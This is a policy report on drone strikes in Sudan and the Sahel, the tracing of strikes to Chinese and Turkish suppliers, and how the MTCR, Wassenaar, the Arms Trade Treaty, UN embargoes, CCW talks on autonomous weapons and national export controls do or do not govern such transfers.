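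The office counted at least 39 drone strikes on markets in the first half of the year, more than on any other target it listed. It also counted at least 20 attacks on civilian vehicles, 17 on fuel tankers and depots, and 16 on health facilities. Death counts don't include all the harm these strikes cause. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) reports that Li Fung, who heads the office's Sudan team, told journalists that power cuts after drone strikes had put dialysis and surgery at risk and disrupted water supplies. Nobody knows how many people have died because of these power cuts.

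ACLED, an American group that compiles reports of political violence, counts combatants as well as civilians. It estimates that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to Magdy (2026), in *Drone strikes kill over 1,000 civilians in Sudan*. Deaths rose by 600 per cent from 2024 and attacks by 81 per cent, so the average attack became more than three times as deadly. Bigger warheads, more crowded targets or better reporting could each explain that increase. Because the UN leaves out combatants, comparing ACLED's 2025 figure with the UN's for 2026 would wrongly suggest a fall.

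Elsewhere in Africa the figures are less complete. *Death on Delivery* (Cole 2025), a Drone Wars UK report on imported MALE drones, gives a total of at least 943 civilians killed in at least 50 incidents in countries including Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan. The average of about 19 deaths per incident suggests that many smaller strikes went unrecorded.

### From a strike back to a supplier

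To connect a death to an exporter, an investigator has to establish who launched the drone, which weapon hit, and how the attacker got it. The evidence was unusually clear for a strike on 7 January 2022 that killed at least 57 people sheltering at a school in Dedebit, in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Human Rights Watch identified fragments of a MAM-L, a small laser-guided bomb that Turkey's Roketsan makes for the TB2 and similar drones. Ethiopia's government was operating TB2s at the time and the Tigrayans had no drones, so there was little doubt about who had attacked. The fragments connect the deaths to a Turkish product, but they don't show that Turkey knew how Ethiopia would use it.

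In Sudan it is harder to identify the attacker, because both sides fly drones and both hit civilians. The UN office attributed strikes that killed at least 152 civilians in West Kordofan in March 2026 to the army, according to JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern*. It attributed 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities between 20 October and 4 November to the RSF. Knowing the attacker narrows the list of possible suppliers but does not identify which one provided the drone. The army has Turkish and Iranian drones and also makes its own attack drone, the Kamin-25. The RSF has Chinese and Serbian models, as well as loitering munitions whose origin Allen could not establish.

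Witnesses rarely see enough of a drone to identify its model, and specialists disagree too. Allen lists the CH-4 among the RSF's drones, while researchers who studied satellite images of Nyala identified the CH-95 or FH-95. Fragments are better evidence than sightings. Amnesty used them to trace a Chinese bomb at al-Malha, and UN investigators found the remains of a YIHA III. But there are few such cases compared with the 1,630 deaths in the UN's total. The UN's announcement does not break that total down by army, model or maker, so it cannot show how many Sudanese civilians Turkish or Chinese drones have killed.

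### Pilots or software

Nobody has publicly tied any of these civilian deaths to an AI function. The documented harm comes overwhelmingly from drones that people flew remotely or sent to preset coordinates. Crews on the ground fly the TB2, the Wing Loong and the Mohajer and decide when to release a weapon. Sudan Tribune reports that the RSF's Colombian contractors operated reconnaissance, strike and one-way attack drones.

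A 2024 analysis carried by allAfrica found only two possible deployments of autonomous weapons in Africa, and only one in combat, the disputed use of the Kargu-2 in Libya. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's Israeli-made Harops could home in on radar signals by themselves, much as the older Harpy does. Allen writes of "drone swarm attacks" on El Fasher but gives no evidence that the drones coordinated.

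AI may still have played some part. Turkey supplies its customers with AI-supported software upgrades, and a crew could have used such software to keep a camera on a moving vehicle that a person had chosen. Casualty investigators don't record whether crews used it, and they would seldom find evidence of it at a strike site. Most of the harm so far required only cameras, guided bombs and crews willing to attack places such as markets.

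### How far armed groups have caught up

In April 2025 Allen wrote that armed groups were increasingly challenging the technological advantage that governments usually hold. By October 2026 Allen had concluded, in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (2026), that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage and that governments will need layered defences.

Governments have kept buying drones. Allen's earlier study counted at least 15 agreements a year since 2020, with Nigeria (18 in all), Algeria (15), Ethiopia (12) and Morocco (11) signing the most. Turkey had signed 32 agreements with African buyers, 28 of them since 2021, and China had signed 27. Allen also counted nine countries where armed groups had used military drones. Small Wars Journal was still using that figure in January 2026, so it may be too low.

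Mali is the clearest example of the gap closing. Its army, with Russian mercenaries and Turkish TB2 drones, took the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg rebels in November 2023. On 25 April 2026 the FLA, the rebels' successor movement, seized it back from Malian and Russian troops, as a photograph in Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) records. FLA fighters then used FPV drones to harass the retreating Russians, according to ADF. In 2025 the group had brought down an army helicopter at Tessalit in an operation that used a FlyDragon drone, according to Lawfare.

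The FLA and JNIM attacked Kidal together, so drones were only one reason it fell. The groups also use drones for propaganda, because every attack produces a video. According to ADF, insurgents use the footage to discredit the army and its Russian allies and to recruit.

Four militant groups now operate armed drones across Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria, Lyammouri and Milnes report, but some use them far more than others. JNIM was behind more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). ACLED has recorded only 16 drone incidents involving Islamic State's West Africa branch since 2014, ten of them attacks. It recorded 145 drone strikes by all sides in the Sahel in 2024. JNIM averaged about 35 cases a year, so governments probably still carried out most of those strikes.

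Armed groups have caught up with armies mainly at short range. A quadcopter or FPV drone can threaten an outpost, a convoy or a parked aircraft, and few African armies can reliably stop one. None of the four Sahelian groups has anything with the range of a MALE drone. A group without state backing would struggle to obtain or hide a typical TB2 package, which includes six aircraft, ground stations and months of training.

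The RSF has such backing and has come much closer to matching a government. In early 2025 it accounted for less than a tenth of recorded drone strikes in Sudan. By the autumn of 2026 it was hitting power stations and fuel depots in 11 of the country's 18 states.

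## International rules on drone and autonomous weapon transfers

Four sets of international rules are relevant to armed drone exports from China and Turkey. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement are voluntary agreements among governments that supply weapons and technology. The Arms Trade Treaty binds the states that join it, and a UN arms embargo binds every UN member. Turkey belongs to both voluntary agreements but has not ratified the treaty, while China has joined the treaty but neither voluntary agreement.

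| | Force | China | Turkey | Small AI-guided munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Voluntary | Outside; applied in 2004 without success | Member since 1997 | Below its limits |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Voluntary | Outside | Member since 1996 | Listed if built for military use |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding on parties | Party since 2020 | Signed in 2013, not ratified | Mostly outside its categories |
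| UN arms embargoes | Binding on all UN members | Bound; can veto new ones | Bound | Covered, but only for embargoed places |

### The MTCR's payload and range test

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987, when the G7 countries agreed to restrain exports of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. It now has 35 members. Its strictest class, Category I, covers any missile or uncrewed aircraft able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, and members should normally refuse to export one. Drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load fall into Category II, where members judge each sale on its merits. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, who should consult it before making the same sale. But each government issues its own export licences, and the regime has no penalties for members that ignore its guidelines.

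The MTCR's technical annex defines a drone's range and payload. Range is the one-way distance it can fly on full tanks at its most economical speed, regardless of the reach of its radio link. Payload includes bombs, removable cameras and other mission equipment. Under the annex, governments should also consider whether an aircraft could carry more by taking less fuel.

Baykar advertises an endurance of 27 hours for the TB2 and a cruising speed of about 130 km/h, which gives its range:

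27 h × 130 km/h ≈ 3,500 km

That is more than ten times the limit, even though the TB2's ordinary radio link reaches less than 300 km. Its payload of 150 kg is less than a third of the limit, however, so it belongs in Category II. The same method gives these rough results for the other three drones, using the makers' payloads:

| Drone | Payload | One-way range | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | about 3,500 km | Category II |
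| CH-4 (China) | 345 kg | over 2,000 km | Category II |
| Wing Loong II (China) | 480 kg | about 4,000 km | Category II by 20 kg |
| Akıncı (Turkey) | 1,500 kg | over 5,000 km | Category I |

The Wing Loong II can carry 480 kg of weapons under its wings. Its camera turret also counts as payload under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), so the aircraft probably exceeds the regime's 500 kg threshold. China is not a member, so the threshold does not bind it. In the early 1990s it promised the United States that it would follow the MTCR's original guidelines, but it has since sold Iraq the CH-5, which carries about a tonne.

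The Akıncı is the clearest Category I aircraft of the four, and it is made in Turkey, which, unlike China, has joined the MTCR. The guidelines allow Category I exports on rare occasions, if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the aircraft. Baykar counts 16 customer countries for the Akıncı, so its exports are hard to describe as rare. Membership has not stopped Turkey from selling the kind of drone that the MTCR restricts most.

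Small munitions don't come close to the limits. Skydagger's ten-inch FPV drone carries 3 kg for up to 10 km, 0.6 per cent of the Category I payload and about 3 per cent of the range. Adding software that finds and follows targets changes neither number. Baykar's K2, with a 200 kg warhead and a range above 2,000 km, falls into Category II whether it flies to fixed coordinates or picks its own target. For shorter-range drones, the annex mentions autonomous flight only for those that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, because of the danger of chemical and biological attack.

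### Washington's new readings of the MTCR

The United States has unilaterally loosened how it applies the MTCR in steps. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones flying slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption against selling the Reaper. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to re-evaluate the MTCR's restrictions and consider supplying Category I items to certain partners.

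That September, Reuters reported that the State Department would go further and treat large drones like crewed fighters, which the MTCR does not cover. The change would clear the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 Reapers. A further order in February 2026 set out an "America First" arms transfer strategy, which uses foreign sales to expand American weapons production and favours buyers that invest in their own defence. The order also directs officials to look for ways to streamline end-use monitoring and the approval of third-party transfers, the checks meant to catch re-exports.

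Supporters of these changes argue that American restraint let China and Turkey take the market. Jordan's purchase of Chinese CH-4Bs fits this argument, but the MTCR explains only some of the American refusals to sell. The Predator that the UAE wanted to arm carries about 200 kg, so it was never in Category I, and Washington chose to withhold the armed version. The rules also did not hinder the TB2, with which Turkey took the lead in the market.

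Critics expect looser American rules to add another seller rather than replace existing ones, and the limited evidence supports this view. CNAS's count of armed-drone sales covers more than three years after the first American rule change and still puts the United States far behind Turkey and China. Saudi Arabia was already buying from both when it asked for Reapers, so an American sale may not displace a Chinese or Turkish one. Washington has also made it harder to object to the Akıncı, since Turkey can say that it too treats slow drones as aircraft.

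The change could still give the United States some control over how a customer behaves, because Reaper crews need American parts, munitions and software for years. But the 2026 order also seeks to lighten the checks after delivery, which weakens that argument.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers far more goods than the MTCR. Its members keep common lists of munitions and dual-use goods, write them into their national laws, and tell one another about major arms deliveries to non-members. Changes to the lists need the agreement of every member, including Russia.

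Any drone built for military use is on the munitions list, whatever its size, so a Turkish Kargu needs a licence even though it is far below the MTCR's limits. The dual-use list covers civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI advertises a flight time of 46 minutes for its Mavic 3 and resistance to winds of 12 metres per second (43.2 km/h). On those figures the Mavic 3, one of the most widely used military camera drones in Ukraine, is just outside the list, and China would not have to apply the list anyway.

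Wassenaar's munitions list covers software written specially for a listed weapon, so a Turkish firm needs a licence to export targeting code it develops for a loitering munition. But Wassenaar's dual-use controls exempt software that anyone can download, such as YOLOv5, the network that the V2U reportedly runs. The MTCR's annex has a similar gap, because it covers sensors that find a vehicle's bearings from the terrain only if they were designed or modified for Category I systems.

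Negotiators could add an entry for target-recognition software, but they would struggle to define it. A network that finds tanks differs from one that finds tractors mainly in its training images. A licensing officer can weigh a warhead or time a flight but has nothing comparable to measure in software.

### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in December 2014, governments must consider what a buyer will do with a weapon. Article 6 prohibits a party from approving a transfer that would break a Security Council embargo, or one where it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For all other exports, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, consider ways to reduce it, and refuse the export if the risk remains "overriding".

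The treaty took effect for China in October 2020, after the UAE had imported Chinese AH-4 howitzers but before Norinco made the GB50A bomb found in Darfur. China therefore had to assess the risk before exporting that bomb, and if the UAE was the buyer, the assessment had to consider the allegations against it. No outside body can demand to see the assessment, because the treaty has no inspectors, only a secretariat that collects reports.

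Turkey signed the treaty in 2013 but has never ratified it, so these articles did not bind the country when Baykar contracted to arm Sudan's military. The UAE has also signed without ratifying.

The treaty covers large armed drones but can leave out small ones. It applies to eight categories of weapon, including combat aircraft and missiles, and governments may not define them more narrowly than the UN's register of arms transfers did when the treaty took effect. Large armed drones count as combat aircraft. The register includes missiles only if they have a range of at least 25 km, so a quadcopter carrying an explosive for 10 km is not covered unless a government chooses to include it. The treaty covers parts only when the exporter supplies them in a form that makes it possible to assemble a listed weapon, so a shipment of motors for FPV drones would not normally qualify.

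### UN embargoes have no payload limit

The Security Council's arms embargoes on Libya and Darfur cover weapons and related materiel of all types, including small AI-guided munitions. The UN Panel of Experts could therefore list Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a violation without first deciding whether the weapon was autonomous.

The panel could report the violation, but only the Council could act on it, and the Council imposed no penalty on Turkey. Inspections at sea are also hard to enforce. In November 2020 German troops from the EU's embargo patrol began searching a Turkish freighter bound for Libya, but they stopped when Ankara objected. They had found no weapons by then. An embargo also doesn't cover deliveries outside its boundaries, such as those to Port Sudan.

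### A summit on military AI

None of these rules covers how much autonomy a weapon may have. Governments discuss that question in two other places. One is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which met for the third time in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. China and the United States did not sign. Support has shrunk since 2024, when about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a similar document in Seoul. The declaration is voluntary and would not stop a signatory from exporting weapons.

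### Defining an autonomous weapon

The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days to work on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

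The report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this wording replaced an earlier phrase about "functionally integrated" components. Parts can operate together without being that closely integrated. Sari argues that when different sensors in a network feed a weapon at different moments, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination counts as such a weapon.

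According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that in his own reading the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a weapon that engages a particular formation chosen by the people planning the attack from one that searches for anything in a category, such as tanks.

On that reading, the description does not cover a drone that has only terminal guidance, because a person has chosen the target. It does cover the Kargu-2 if the drone has the autonomous mode that STM advertised, even when a pilot flies it by hand, and the V2U if analysts are right that it selects targets. A guidance module sent by parcel is not a weapon system until someone fits it to an armed drone.

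### The deleted rule on transfers

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, did restrict exports. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). They could keep or transfer a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

On 3 September 2026, a day before the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts finished, its chair removed paragraph 34. He said that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that he feared "should" would weaken existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript of that day's session (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He added that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted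 the deletion, and Austria described the paragraph as containing "manufacturing and other issues".

The transcript does not quote the paragraph, but it was almost certainly the transfer rule, which came fourth in the December draft's list of prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), on the July draft, places the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, and its description of paragraph 32 matches the second item in the December list. Armenia, which had faced imported drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, then told the session that it would have welcomed something on the risks of transfer and diversion.

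Deleting the rule probably mattered less than it seems, because it covered only weapons that *cannot* be used lawfully, and hardly any exporter would describe its product that way. Turkey could have argued that a Kargu-2 is lawful with a pilot in control, or against tanks in open desert. The rule would have been useful mainly as a starting point for further rules on transfers, since the word "transferring" appeared nowhere else in the draft.

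The ICRC asked for two rules that would have set tighter limits. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and the other would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that an autonomous weapon might still attack after it has stopped carrying soldiers and returned to civilian use. Many of the vehicles near the front in Ukraine pose this problem. The ICRC also warned that armed groups could acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could spread to policing and crime.

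### China's and Turkey's positions

Turkey joined the consensus but attached a statement saying that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It also said that the report's references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control over a weapon. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, and it said it would carry out reviews only under its own obligations.

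In the last part of its statement, Turkey said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity or require anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Without access to code or data, a foreign government would have little means of checking what a Turkish drone's software does. The statement would suit Baykar and STM, but it doesn't prove that Ankara was speaking for them, since every arms-exporting country has reason to protect its firms' secrets.

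China's public position is more supportive of new rules and less specific. Its delegate welcomed the report and supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. China also asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept. In 2018 it told the experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly at the time, requiring among other things that they be able to learn and expand their own functions beyond what people expect. Even a V2U without a modem would probably not meet that definition, so a ban on those terms would not affect China's drone exports.

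### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that, at the experts' March session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week. By November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) held that the September report was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, though it left out some of the progress made.

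The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will wait until the drafting ends to decide whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

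The new mandate improves on the old one because the experts are now to draft an instrument, not just its elements. But no restriction can take effect before 2028, and the consensus rule still gives the United States, Russia, China and Turkey each a veto. If the drafters want to restore a rule on transfers, they have a precedent in the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids parties to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state entity.

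## Export licensing and sanctions by individual governments

National governments, not international bodies, issue export licences, so the rules on drone transfers have force only where a government applies them. The Chinese and Turkish governments decide what their own companies may ship. The United States and the European Union have no say in those decisions, but they can sanction companies that supply Russia, Iran or Sudan.

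### How China licenses weapons and civilian goods

China licenses arms and dual-use goods through separate agencies. Under its Export Control Law of 2020, only state-approved companies may export arms. SASTIND, the defence-industry regulator, and the military's Equipment Development Department decide on these sales, including those of the Wing Loong II drone. The Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use goods, including large civilian drones.

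A Chinese exporter of dual-use goods applies for a licence through its provincial commerce department. It submits the contract, a technical description of the goods, details of the importer, and proof of who the final user is and what the goods are for. The Ministry of Commerce refers cases with a major effect on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet.

China extended its export licensing rules to civilian drones in 2015. The thresholds matched those of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to *中国商務部によるドローン及びその関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023), a study by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC. Exporters needed a licence for any drone with a range of at least 300 km, and for any that an operator could fly beyond sight for at least an hour. The 2015 rules did not cover parts.

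### The 2023 controls and the ban on military use

By early 2023 journalists were using Russian customs records to count Chinese drones going to Russia. The New York Times found about $12 million worth, made by 26 Chinese companies and sold through 70 exporters, and more than half were DJI products. Nikkei, the Japanese business daily, found 37 drones listed in import records as for the "special military operation", Moscow's name for the war. In April China's commerce ministry called such reports groundless, and in July it announced two sets of drone export controls, which took effect on 1 September 2023.

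One set of controls covered parts, including engines above 16 kilowatts, radar, infrared cameras, and lasers that mark targets for guided weapons. The broad infrared rule applied to cameras that sense wavelengths between 780 and 30,000 nanometres, which include the heat given off by people and engines. It also applied to any camera in which one pixel covers less than 2.5 milliradians, or 2.5 metres at a distance of one kilometre. A laser needed a licence if it worked reliably above 55°C and met one of four further tests, such as a pulse energy above 80 millijoules.

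But the rules on engines, cameras, lasers and radios applied only to parts made specially for drones already on the 2015 list. An FPV drone flies for well under half an hour, so it was not on that list, and a camera or motor made for it needed no licence.

The other set was temporary and covered some drones that fell below the 2015 thresholds. It applied to drones that could fly for more than 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kg at take-off or 4 kg empty, and had at least one feature useful to an army, such as a device for dropping objects or an infrared camera able to detect temperature differences below 0.04°C. A Mavic weighs about a kilogram, and a DJI sales manager said at the time that the company's ordinary products would not be affected.

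The ministry also banned exporters from shipping any drone below the thresholds if they knew, or should have known, that it would be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes. CISTEC notes that this went further than China's general law, whose equivalent clause does not cover ordinary military use. From September 2023, a Chinese company that knowingly sold Mavics for use by the Russian or Ukrainian army was therefore breaking Chinese rules.

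China's revised drone export controls took effect on 1 September 2024. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reports that the ministry lifted the temporary controls, kept the ban on exports for military use, and changed the limits for infrared cameras and lasers. It also added controls on high-precision inertial sensors, which measure a drone's acceleration and rotation so that it can track its position when jammers block satellite signals. That December the government repealed its separate drone announcements, listed in CISTEC's *2024年12月1日より廃止の公告* (2024), and moved the controls into a single list of dual-use goods.

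### Looser on drones, tighter on parts

China's newest drone export controls took effect on 18 November 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, describes them, and this table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Item | 2015 | September 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones flown beyond the operator's sight | 1 hour or more; 30 minutes or more if able to fly in gusts of 46.3 km/h | Same, plus some heavier drones temporarily | 3 hours or more; from 30 minutes to 3 hours, if able to fly in such gusts, a filing is enough |
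| Spraying drones | Tank of 20 litres or more | Same | Tank over 80 litres |
| Engines made for listed drones | Not covered | Over 16 kW | Same, plus small jets and high-altitude piston engines |
| Infrared cameras and target-marking lasers | Not covered | Covered | Covered, with limits revised in 2024 |
| High-precision inertial sensors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered since 2024 |
| Radios | Not covered | Range over 50 km, or control of more than 10 drones | 1 watt of radiated power, or control of more than 10 drones |
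| Autopilots made for drones | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Guo Xiaobing, who heads arms-control research at a Chinese state think tank, explains the changes in Yicai's *优化无人机出口管制及时且必要* (2026). The ministry also added certain brushless motors, electronic speed controllers and carbon-fibre propeller blades, along with technology for flight control, autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance. Ukrainian and Russian workshops buy these kinds of parts, but the controls cover only models above set technical limits. The rule on autopilots could matter more, because it covers autopilots made for any drone. Whether it covers the cheap circuit boards in FPV drones depends on how customs officers interpret the word "autopilot". The rules have been in force for less than three weeks, so trade figures cannot yet show any effect.

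According to Guo, the ministry has also dropped the ban on exporting unlisted drones for known military use, which had covered sales to ordinary armies. Exporters must still apply for a licence if a sale may endanger China's national security or serve terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Guo supports the new rules and has no obvious reason to invent a change that Beijing's critics could use. The change is in tension with the ministry's statement, made the same day, that China firmly opposes the illegal use of drones for non-peaceful purposes.

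Guo argues that farming and delivery drones now commonly fly for long periods and carry heavy loads, and that other countries have loosened their rules too. The United States did so twice in 2026. In August, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule easing restrictions on certain civilian drones because they "do not provide any significant military or intelligence capabilities" (BIS, 2026). *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the rule aims to make American drone makers more competitive. Each government can now cite the other's looser rules to justify loosening its own.

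### Magnets and American buyers

Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add so that magnets stay strong when hot. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on five more elements and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended them as part of a trade deal with Washington. The April rules stayed in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The suspended measures also cover lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

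China has also suspended its ban on selling germanium, which is used in thermal camera lenses, to the United States. The current suspension runs until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in place.

Other measures depend on who the buyer is. In June 2026 the ministry added ten American organisations to its export control list, including the drone maker Teal, whose Golden Eagle quadcopter competes with the Mavic for military use, and its parent company, Red Cat (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). From 30 June exporters of drones and parts had to give customs full details of the recipient. Since 5 August the ministry has reviewed every export of listed drone items to the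 United States case by case. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes the August measure as part of Beijing's response to new American limits on Chinese technology and to Washington's blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese companies.

The timing of these measures follows the dispute between Beijing and Washington more closely than it follows any war. Drone makers in other countries can lose or regain access to Chinese magnets because of trade talks they are not part of.

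### Does China favour Russia over Ukraine?

Tollast writes that China has tightened its export controls on Ukraine in particular, while more drone parts flow to Russia and Chinese firms help to assemble drones there. He adds that China now limits or closely scrutinises Ukraine's access to magnets. But a Chinese ministry spokesperson said in 2023 that the controls did not target any country, according to Zhong's report *China* (2023) in the state newspaper China Daily.

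The trade figures partly support the charge. China's direct drone shipments to Ukraine in the first half of 2024 came to about $200,000, a tiny fraction of those to Russia. But Chinese parts kept reaching Ukraine in large quantities, so there was nothing like a blockade. The reported sales of parts to Russia can't show which country received more, because they cover only buyers under sanctions.

Complete drones test enforcement better than parts do, because the ban on known military use applied only to drones. Fortune reported that in April 2024, seven months after the ban took effect, American officials told the Associated Press that Chinese sales to Russia had surged and that the two countries were working to produce drones together in Russia. The officials spoke anonymously and gave no figures. If they were right, the ban did little to stop Russia from buying.

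The evidence supports the claim that Russia has better access to Chinese factories than Ukraine does, but it does not yet show that Chinese licensing officers refuse Ukraine what they grant to Russia. Some of Russia's advantage could come from ordinary business, since Russia borders China and places very large orders. The strongest sign of official tolerance is the series of tenders under which a state-owned Chinese company was to supply carbon-fibre material to a sanctioned Russian plant. A count of licences granted and refused for each destination would do much to settle the question, but China's commerce ministry does not publish one.

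The spokesperson's claim that the controls target nobody was true of their wording in 2023, but it stopped being true when the ministry began applying special reviews to American buyers.

### Turkey's system

Turkey's main statute, Law No. 5201 of 2004, requires companies to get the defence ministry's permission to make or export weapons. Officials told Crisis Group that sales agreements forbid buyers to target civilians, in addition to the usual ban on re-export without Ankara's consent. They said Turkey bans exports to countries it expects to use drones in breach of humanitarian or human rights law.

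Some Western defence experts told the same researchers that Ankara has a "no-questions-asked policy". Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because Turkey does not publish the licences it refuses. The best-documented halt concerns Ethiopia. In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the war with Tigray, which both governments denied. A Turkish official told Crisis Group in early 2023 that Ankara had nevertheless briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia after American criticism. So Turkey can stop deliveries when it wants to, and in this case it seems to have done so because an ally complained. It has also sold drones to Mali and Burkina Faso, which Western countries were generally reluctant to arm.

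The clearest limit on Turkish drone exports is on sales to Russia. Haluk Bayraktar said in 2022 that Baykar would never supply Russia, and Turkey continued to arm Ukraine. When Vladimir Putin complained about the TB2s in Ukraine, Turkey replied that it was not responsible for how the buyer used them. That answer is hard to reconcile with contracts that restrict whom buyers may attack.

Turkey has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, although in March 2023 it stopped letting sanctioned goods pass through its territory to Russia. A Turkish company that sells civilian electronics to Russia may therefore not be breaking any Turkish law.

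In December 2023, Crisis Group asked Turkey to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and enforce it strictly, to pay more attention to oversight and end-use conditions, and to work out best practices with its NATO partners for protecting civilians and keeping drones from escalating conflicts. It argued that restraint would serve Turkey's interests, since exports can damage its reputation and its relations with other states. Egypt, for instance, had objected to Turkish drone sales to Ethiopia while Ankara was trying to repair ties with Cairo.

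Some Turkish officials replied that drones let weaker states deter stronger enemies. Crisis Group also anticipated the objection that Russia, China or Iran would take any market Turkey left. That objection is weakest where Turkish drones are hardest to replace, and Crisis Group's account of customers' dependence on Turkish ammunition and upgrades suggests that Ankara has more leverage than it uses. But Crisis Group concedes that commercial and political interests often stop exporters from cancelling sales after a breach. Baykar's contract with Sudan's army, signed a month before the proposals appeared, is an example. Publishing export refusals would be an easier first step than ratification and would let outsiders check officials' private claims.

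### Sanctions on foreign suppliers

A government that can't refuse a licence for another country's drone exports can still sanction the seller, usually by freezing the seller's assets and forbidding its own citizens to deal with the seller. The United States has used such measures against procurement networks for Iran's Shahed drones and against Defense Industries System, the Sudanese army company that later bought from Baykar.

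The European Union has been more cautious with Chinese firms. In 2023 it drew up a list of companies accused of helping Russia evade sanctions, many of them in mainland China, according to a Nikkei report cited by CISTEC. After Beijing promised to press them to change, the EU sanctioned only companies based in Hong Kong. The same package of June 2023 also let the EU ban exports of certain sensitive goods to any country that persistently fails to prevent their re-export to Russia, but only after officials have tried outreach and assistance.

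Secondary sanctions punish a foreign company for doing business with someone already under sanctions. In September 2023 the United States sanctioned five companies based in Turkey, including traders it accused of sending electronics and sensors to Russia. That December it threatened foreign banks with penalties for handling payments for Russia's military industry. The threat affects traders most, because they need a bank for every shipment and banks can easily drop them.

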